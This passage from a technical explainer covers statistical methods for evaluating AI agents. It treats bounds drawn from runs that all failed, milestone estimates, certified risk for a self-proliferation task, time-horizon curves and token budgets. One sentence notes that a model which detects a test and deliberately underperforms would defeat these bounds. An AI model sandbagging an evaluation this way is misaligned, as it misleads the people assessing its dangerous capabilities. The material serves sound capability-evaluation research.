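| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

In general, it takes about 3k/ε failures to show that the chance of any success in k attempts is below a small value ε.

### Which runs the limit describes

The limit applies to the task, setup and cap that produced the failures. If the harness stopped all 20 runs at 10M tokens, F(10M) is at most 13.9%, but F(20M) could be anything from 0 to 100%. If all 20 runs had ended with wrong answers before the cap, the 13.9% limit would hold for larger caps too, because at most 13.9% of runs would avoid a wrong answer within the first 10M tokens.

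Failures spread across different tasks support a weaker claim about each task. If a model fails five times on each of 20 tasks, the 100 failures limit its average success rate on those tasks to 3%. But its success rate on any particular task could be as high as 45%, because only five of the failures concern that task. The limit on its average success rate across a wider pool of similar tasks is 13.9%, the same as for 20 runs, because runs of the same task may all succeed or fail together.

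A better setup can provide more evidence than additional runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the evidence from a test with no harmful responses by comparing how likely that result is for a safer model and a riskier one. With 520 prompts, the result is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the test barely distinguishes two models with those lower rates.

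Suppose, for illustration, that an attack works 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on safe ones. A single failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model. If the attack worked 90% of the time on both, a failure would be no evidence either way. This is why Kaur attributes a measured harm rate to the model together with the attack method and scoring rule. The calculations also assume that trials are roughly independent. A model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms could fail every run for the same reason, and more runs would then add little evidence.

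### Testing one step at a time

When complete successes are too rare to observe, evaluators can test the steps of a task separately. A failed run does not by itself show whether the agent ever reached the step of interest. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing the results of earlier work, but in most of its failures it had never obtained those results.

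In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for tasks that no model had been seen to complete. An evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each one, the evaluator starts several runs from a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete, then multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

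The starting state can come from a human-written solution or from a run in which the model passed the previous milestone.

Suppose a task has two steps and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so it completes the task once in 400 runs on average. An evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts at each step, the evaluator would expect about five successes per step. Multiplying the two step success rates then estimates the task's success rate with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 from the complete runs.

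Engineers use a related method, subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models, with increasingly severe behaviour in place of milestones. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts that produced the most severe responses and generates variations of them. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

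The milestone method still needs a way to handle steps with no successes, because a single observed rate of zero would make the whole product zero. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior, which gives an average estimate of 1/12 for a step with zero successes in ten attempts. For four such steps, the product is 1 in 20,736. With the same data, the Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, gives 1/22 per step and 1 in 234,256 for the task, which is about 11 times smaller.

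*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict with each other. It recommends a prior based on what the analyst knows, and cautions that deliberately conservative values can have the opposite of their intended effect in further calculations.

### Paying for an expert's help

For milestones the agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible actions and sorts them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems likely to make progress.

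The method adjusts for this help according to the position of the chosen action. Choosing the i-th action on the list counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, so the estimated success probability is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the third. The factors add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as a prior for the position of the right action.

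The method underestimates the agent's chance of success on easy steps. When almost every sampled action would make progress, the agent hardly needs the expert, but each step still cuts the estimate at least in half. A task with ten trivial steps would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024, even if the agent always completed it.

### Both methods on ten tasks

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks that models could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with observed success rates. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are now old. The ten tasks involved logic puzzles, calculations and short programs, and each had two to eight milestones. The researchers chose them because each step depended on the one before.

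Each task had 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from the model's own successful work on earlier ones, with only the messages left in its 30-message budget. An evaluator who restarts the budget at each milestone would be estimating success under a larger total cap.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Its 97.5% upper limit | Expert best-of-N | Complete runs, every step in order | Complete runs, final answer only |
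|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% | 27% | 29% |
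| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |

When a run had to pass every milestone in order, the milestone intervals contained the observed success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates were above the upper limit. Agents had found ways to finish without following the prescribed steps, which the milestone method does not count. Underestimating a dangerous capability is more harmful than overestimating it.

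Two of the seven misses, on the marathon and Collatz tasks, are weak evidence because the rates exceeded the limits by less than 2 points, and an observed rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4 points. The gaps for the scavenger hunt and freon tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

The test also provides little evidence about very rare successes, the cases Phuong and colleagues designed the method for. Only the agent-script task had a success rate below 20%, and for that task the milestone estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 30, depending on the scoring. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions that made the next step harder. When the researchers restarted the second step from a human-written solution, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which was above both observed rates.

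Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates hardly correlated with the true rates. In the "double then double" task, the agent submits the number 1 and then keeps doubling it. The agent did this correctly in 96% of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, the value that eight first choices in a row would give (1/256). Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could turn the method's penalties into reliable probabilities, because adding trivial steps to an easy task eventually makes its total penalty as large as a hard task's.

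### When separate steps look too easy

More recent evidence shows that step-by-step tests can also overestimate success. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from a clean state. Multiplying the four rates gives a predicted 41% chance of completing all four in one run. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of runs, something about the longer run, such as the agent's own earlier mistakes, has probably made the later repairs harder.

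The ChainSWE benchmark contains 100 chains of software bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code.

On another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, scores on separate milestones were around 80% or higher, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. That comparison is harder to interpret because the separate scores have not been multiplied along each chain. With an 80% success rate on each step, the chance of completing four steps in a row would be 41% even if the later steps became no harder.

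Peng and colleagues recommend comparing the predicted rate with actual complete runs. The comparison is informative only if the predicted rate is well above zero. If the success rate predicted from the steps is 41%, 20 failures in 20 complete runs would be strong evidence that the prediction is wrong. If it is 1 in 400, there is a 95% chance that all 20 runs would fail even if the prediction were right.

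### From one attempt to a whole campaign

An agent in the real world may be able to try a task many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use a record of runs that all failed to calculate how many attempts an agent can have before the risk that it completes the task exceeds a chosen limit. This number depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

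They use results that Phuong and colleagues obtained on "Implement paper", a four-milestone task from a set of tests for self-proliferation, the ability of an AI system to spread and sustain itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each milestone. A step attempt is one try at one milestone, so completing the task takes at least four. If each failure erases all progress, the 40 failures for either model support, at 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% that the model completes the task within 169 step attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same bound holds for only 10 step attempts.

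The calculation has four steps:

1. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances of passing the four milestones in one attempt. The observed record has probability [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰. Rule out all combinations for which this is below 2.5%.
2. Among the combinations that remain, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when they are equally hard. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 2.5% gives p = 8.8%, and p⁴ is about 1 in 16,600.
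3. If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row. In B attempts, such a sequence can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possibilities. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3)p⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169.
4. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any point. Ten attempts offer 210 ways to place them, compared with 7 when they must be consecutive. The risk is 0.8% for 10 attempts and 1.2% for 11.

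The table shows how quickly the two cases diverge when p is 8.8%.

| Step attempts | Completion risk if failure erases all progress | Completion risk if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | At most 0.3% | 65% |
| 169 | At most 1.0% | Over 99.9% |

The bound for the first case is slightly loose because it adds the probabilities of sequences that cannot all happen. A computer-assisted proof raised the budget from 169 to 185 attempts, the most that this method can certify from the 40 failures.

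The difference grows with the size of the campaign. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million step attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures if the agent always has to start again, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. The number of failures needed grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of attempts in the first case, and in direct proportion to it in the second.

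Agents can sometimes keep their progress after a failed attempt. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes software that saves the state of a computer whenever an agent passes a milestone and starts further attempts from there. The developers use it to collect examples of long tasks that agents have trouble finishing in a single attempt. But an intruder who is detected and locked out of a network might have to begin again. If only some milestones have checkpoints, the results fall between these two extremes.

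### What the forty failures cannot test

Under full reset, the same 40 failures also cover 166 complete trials, each lasting until the agent fails or finishes the task. An evaluator who tested only complete trials would need about 61,000 failures to support that claim. Forty are enough here because the calculation multiplies four small probabilities, which requires assumptions that the 40 failures do not test.

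The agent must be unable to reach the goal without passing every milestone in order. Its chance of passing each milestone must also be no higher than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the link between prepared and real states.

Evidence on this assumption is mixed. The ChainSWE agents did worse when they continued from their own work, so tests from clean states would have overstated the risk, which is safer than understating it. But the agents tested by Højmark and colleagues often succeeded without following the prescribed steps, and a certificate would not cover those successes. An agent could also exceed the tested success rates if it learns from its failures and improves later in a campaign, or if its attempts have a larger token cap than the test allowed.

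The calculation can be wrong if milestones share a hidden cause of success, even if every milestone has the same average success rate in testing and deployment. Suppose an agent chooses a plan at the start of each campaign, and passes every milestone if the plan is good but none if it is bad. If it finds a good plan 8.8% of the time, and each test starts with a new choice of plan, there is a 2.5% chance that all 40 tests fail, as in the original calculation.

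But such an agent would complete the whole task in 8.8% of campaigns, using only four step attempts. Multiplying the pass rates of the four milestones predicts 0.006%. The prediction is too low because an agent that passes the first milestone has a good plan and is then certain to pass the other three. An evaluator could look for this pattern by letting agents that pass one milestone continue to the next, but in an all-failure record no agent has passed any.

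## How does the budget change estimates of the longest task a model can do?

Tasks that a model fails every time tend to be long, so evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and it reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. The time horizon depends heavily on the budget, because long tasks use the most tokens.

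### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. For most tasks, they timed professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted the curve

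p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a logarithmic time axis, this is a falling logistic curve. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

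A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

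### What a cap does to the fitted curve

A hypothetical model has a β of 1 and a 50% horizon of 8 hours when its tokens are unlimited. It needs 2M tokens for each hour of human work, so a cap of 10M tokens stops every run on a task longer than 5 hours.

| Human time | Success without a cap | Success with a 10M cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 97% |
| 30 minutes | 94% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 89% |
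| 2 hours | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 0% |

A logistic curve fitted to the last column, weighting each length equally, has a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours instead of 8, and an 80% horizon of 1.7 hours instead of 2. The 50% horizon is below 4 hours even though the model completes two-thirds of 4-hour tasks, because one smooth curve has to fit both the gradual decline and the sudden drop to zero. The fitted slope also doubles. An evaluator could conclude that the model is bad at long tasks when it had only run out of tokens.

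Leaving out the 8- and 16-hour tasks would recover the correct horizon, but only because the other five points follow the formula exactly. With real data, the evaluator would be extrapolating to task lengths at which no run had enough budget for a fair test. Token use also varies between runs, so a real cap stops some runs on medium-length tasks and lets some runs on long tasks finish.

### Horizons at 2.5M and 50M tokens

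In July 2026, AISI reported the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. These minimums roughly follow a power law in the time a human takes to do the task, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

AISI cautions that individual tasks vary widely around this trend. Its rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Token use therefore rises about a millionfold from a minute to a 40-hour week, which is only 2,400 times as long. That is a much steeper rise than the fitted exponents imply. The data also cover only solved tasks, so a long task that usually needs more tokens than the cap is either missing or represented by an unusually short run. This could make the fitted exponent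 too low.

AISI then estimated 80% horizons on its cyber tasks at different budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5M to 50M tokens lengthened one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict that this 20-fold increase in budget makes the horizon 20 to 72 times as long. The horizons became only about six and seven times as long, which suggests that models also failed long tasks for other reasons.

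The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

The cap also affects the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50M tokens than at 2.5M. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower cap. If that trend were 60% steeper, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. The trend is steeper at the higher cap because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap understates their abilities more than those of older models.

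Under a low token cap, a model's horizon also depends on how efficiently it uses tokens. The newest model tested by McFadyen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many tokens per solved cyber task as the oldest. Its horizon at 2.5M tokens could therefore be longer even if the oldest model could have solved all the same tasks with a larger budget.

### Why AISI keeps the low cap

AISI still caps the budget at 2.5M tokens for its main series of horizons, although it says that this understates what models can do. The fixed cap makes results comparable over time. Without it, models also succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, because estimating an 80% horizon requires tasks long enough that models succeed only about 80% of the time.

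The suite is nearly too easy for some models, even with the cap. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated at over 8 hours on every attempt within 2.5M tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. These results also show that the power law doesn't set a firm minimum on the tokens a task needs, since an 8-hour task can take fewer tokens than AISI's rough guide suggests for a few hours of work.

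AISI reports a horizon of 14 hours at a budget of 50M tokens, although that budget should make the problem worse. It used a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme parameter values and can give a finite horizon even when the data hardly constrain it. The estimate may then depend on the strength of the penalty. METR had also used a penalty, and when it corrected this in March 2026, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

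AISI states the token cap as part of each result. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the tested budget of 2.5M tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes and resemble those in AISI's suite. If it left out the cap, the estimate would be a claim about the model's ability in general, which the data do not support.

### A constant chance of failure

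Survival analysis can also describe how success falls with task length. The event is then failure, and task length, in minutes of human work, replaces tokens as the time variable. Each task gives a result at only one length, whereas a run can be observed as it uses tokens.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. An agent would behave like this if tasks consisted of many similar steps and failing any step meant failing the task.

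The exponential model has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The logistic estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

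Ord thought the exponential curve fitted the models' results about as well as the logistic curve, though he had not tested this formally. It fitted people's results less well. People completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but their success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

These ratios matter because a 50% chance of success is too low for much useful work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. If horizons double every seven months, Ord's model implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the delay would be just over two years.

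### A falling chance of failure

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which lets the hazard change with task length:

p(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The shape parameter κ was below 1 for every model, so the fitted hazard falls as tasks get longer. κ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton suggested that people are better at correcting their errors, so someone who gets through the start of a task rarely fails later.

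The Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well. Each was the better fit for seven of the 14 language models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR later left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The Weibull again did about as well as the standard logistic, but a logistic with the same slope for all models did best.

Outside the middle of the data, however, the curves diverge. In the next table, every curve has a 50% horizon of one hour, and the logistic has the same slope at that point as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

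| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.1% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 11 minutes | 14 seconds | 13% |

A 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds has no practical meaning, because the formula is extrapolating to a length far shorter than any task an evaluator could set.

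Ord accepted Hamilton's evidence and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. It had been too pessimistic about tasks longer than the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. He reported that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He slightly preferred the Weibull as more plausible, but concluded that the data could not settle the question.

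More tests of the usual kind would not soon distinguish the curves. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart by their failure rates on very easy tasks could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a rate similar to those at 50% and 80%, but this expectation does not extend to their length.

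### What the curve cannot show about a single task

Hamilton and Ord both interpreted a falling hazard as one that falls while an agent works on a task, but a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, could produce the same curve. Zhao also proves that if tasks differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape k, the fitted κ is a lower limit on k. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

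Repeated runs can help distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Two successes on a one-hour task are therefore as likely as one success on a two-hour task if the hazard is constant (k = 1), or on a task of about 1.4 hours if the hazard rises with k = 2.

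Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs that found the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for succeeding in one run. The Weibull model predicts a ratio of 4^(1/k), so k would be about 1.6. This suggests that the hazard rises during a task, whereas the Weibull fits at first seemed to show it falling.

Even this result holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of arithmetic steps. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

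Token limits did not cause the drop for Qwen3-8B, since at most two of the 800 runs in any condition reached its 32,000-token budget. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The chains are artificial, but they show that making a task longer can make its early steps harder. Results recorded only at the end of each task cannot distinguish this effect from a changing hazard.

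An unnoticed cap would distort these estimates too, because it removes successes mainly from the longest tasks. This makes the curve steeper and raises the fitted shape, as in the 10M-token example. An analyst could then mistake a lack of tokens for a hazard that rises with task length.

### METR's estimates up to November 2026

METR's horizon estimates grew quickly in 2026 and became more uncertain. The first three rows of the table come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

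| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. The suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 were estimated to take at least 8 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

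The logistic formula can also raise a model's estimated 50% horizon when the model fails very easy tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its few failures on those tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so the curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves that METR tried changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Using only the private tasks reduced the 50% horizon to about 7 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

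How much a model must improve to increase its horizon tenfold depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve shared by 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their statistical models also predicted held-out results better than the logistic with a shared slope.

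Censoring also affects the human times. METR leaves out failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Its task lengths would increase if it treated someone giving up after three hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Whether the correction is right depends on why people failed, because an attempt that ran out of time is censored, while submitting a wrong answer is a competing outcome.

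METR runs each model six times per task, with a token and time limit on each run, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. It aims for a limit that rarely affects the results, whereas AISI's is low enough to affect them. METR's page does not give the size of its limit, so a reader cannot tell how a horizon would change at half or twice the budget. The two organisations' estimates are also hard to compare because they use different tasks and AISI's main figures are for 80% success.

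In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these model capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's updated set of tests includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff found none of the results useful.

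## How should a limited budget be divided?

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them on more tasks, more runs of each task or longer runs. With 1 billion tokens and a success rate of about 30%, a hundred runs of 10M tokens estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Ten runs of 100M tokens increase the standard error to 14.5 points, but they can show successes that come after 10M tokens, which the shorter runs would miss.

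If the budget allows N runs in total, with K runs per task, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score becomes (KB + W)/N, where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of one task. This is smallest when K is 1, so a new task is more useful than a repeated run if the evaluator wants the average over a wide pool of tasks and can easily get new ones. Other aims, such as estimating pass@k for a large k, require repeated runs no matter how many tasks there are. For pass@k, those runs are most useful on the hardest tasks.

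### Continuing a sample of the unfinished runs

The evaluator does not have to use the same cap for every run. Suppose 100 runs of one task have a cap of 10M tokens, and 30 succeed, 20 end with a wrong answer and 50 reach the cap. If the harness saved the state of the unfinished runs, the evaluator can pick 10 of the 50 at random and let them continue to 100M. If 3 of the 10 succeed, about 30% of all the unfinished runs would probably have done so:

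F(100M) = 30% + 50% × 30% = 45%

Without the second stage, the evaluator would know only that F(100M) was somewhere between 30% and 80%, even before allowing for sampling error.

The variance of the 45% estimate has two parts. If all 50 runs had continued, the estimate would be an ordinary proportion of 100 runs, with variance 0.45 × 0.55/100, or 0.0025. Continuing only 10 of the 50 adds

0.5² × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1/10 − 1/50) = 0.0042

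where 0.5 is the share of unfinished runs and 0.3 is the success rate among them. The total is 0.0067, so the standard error is 8.2 points and the 95% interval is roughly 29% to 61%.

The next table compares this design with others. It assumes that a run uses 10M tokens if it ends before the first cap and 100M if it continues past that cap. A new run with a 100M cap then uses 55M on average, because half of the runs end early.

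| Design | Tokens | Standard error at 10M | Standard error at 100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs, none continued | 1.0 billion | 4.6 points | No estimate |
| 100 runs, 10 of 50 continued | 1.9 billion | 4.6 points | 8.2 points |
| 100 runs, all 50 continued | 5.5 billion | 4.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 68 runs, 14 of 34 continued | 1.9 billion | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 35 runs, all with a 100M cap | 1.9 billion | 7.7 points | 8.4 points |

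Continuing a sample of the unfinished runs takes about a third as many tokens as continuing all of them. Compared with 35 long runs using the same number of tokens, this approach hardly improves the estimate at 100M, but it makes the estimate at 10M much more precise. It saves the most tokens when the short runs already exist. Continuing a sample of them with another 900M tokens then gives a standard error of 8.2 points at 100M, while using those tokens for about 16 new long runs gives 12.4 points from the new runs on their own.

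The evaluator has to randomly choose which runs to continue. If the evaluator continued the ten that looked most promising and seven succeeded, the same formula would give 65%, which is too high. Simply adding the three late successes to the first 30 would give 33%, which is too low because each continued run represents five unfinished ones.

*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) shows how large that second mistake can be. The study covered 8,977 adults in an HIV programme in Kenya, of whom 3,624 had dropped out. Staff looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and learned whether 621 of them were alive. Mortality after one year was 1.7% when estimated from routine records, 2.8% when the deaths staff had discovered were added, and between 9% and 10% when the traced patients were used to represent all the dropouts.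 Staff gave some patients priority and found only about half of those they looked for, so the highest estimate depends on the traced patients resembling the rest.

Since a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz, survey statisticians have followed up random samples of people who did not respond, according to *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. Tam, Holmberg and Wang (2023), in *A note on the optimum allocation of resources*, point out that this method assumes everyone in the follow-up sample responds, which is hard to achieve. AI evaluators have an easier task, because a run still unfinished at 100M tokens counts as a non-success at that budget. But the saved states must load correctly, and the model must not have worked differently because it expected to stop at 10M tokens.

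### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator can start a new run instead of continuing an unfinished one. If the budget allows q independent runs with cap c, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − F(c))^q. If F(10M) is 30%, ten runs of 10M have a 97% chance of at least one success, compared with 45% for one run of 100M.

That comparison is for a single task. If the 30% is instead an average over a benchmark, the model might always solve 30% of the tasks within 10M tokens and never solve the others that quickly. Ten short runs per task would then still solve only 30% of them, so the long run would be better. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) proves that no shorter cap beats an uninterrupted run for every distribution of completion times. When the budget allows at least two of the shorter runs, an uninterrupted run doesn't beat them for every distribution either.

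McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short runs with one long run on five benchmarks. They cut the records of their existing runs at a tenth of the total budget, calculated pass@10, and compared it with the success rate of one run that used the whole budget. The last column gives the total budget at which the ten short runs began to do better.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs better from |
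|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

On the first three benchmarks, where models work with tools and files, one long run was better than several short ones over most of the tested range, because each run needed at least 0.5M to 3M tokens to finish the work. On the other two, where models only answer questions, starting a new run helped almost immediately.

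The averages also hide differences between models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved less of FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also solved less of TerminalBench that way. On all five benchmarks, the advantage of ten runs tended to be smaller for newer models. FrontierMath's average result is close to a tie, though, because the difference of 2.8 points is only a third of one problem.

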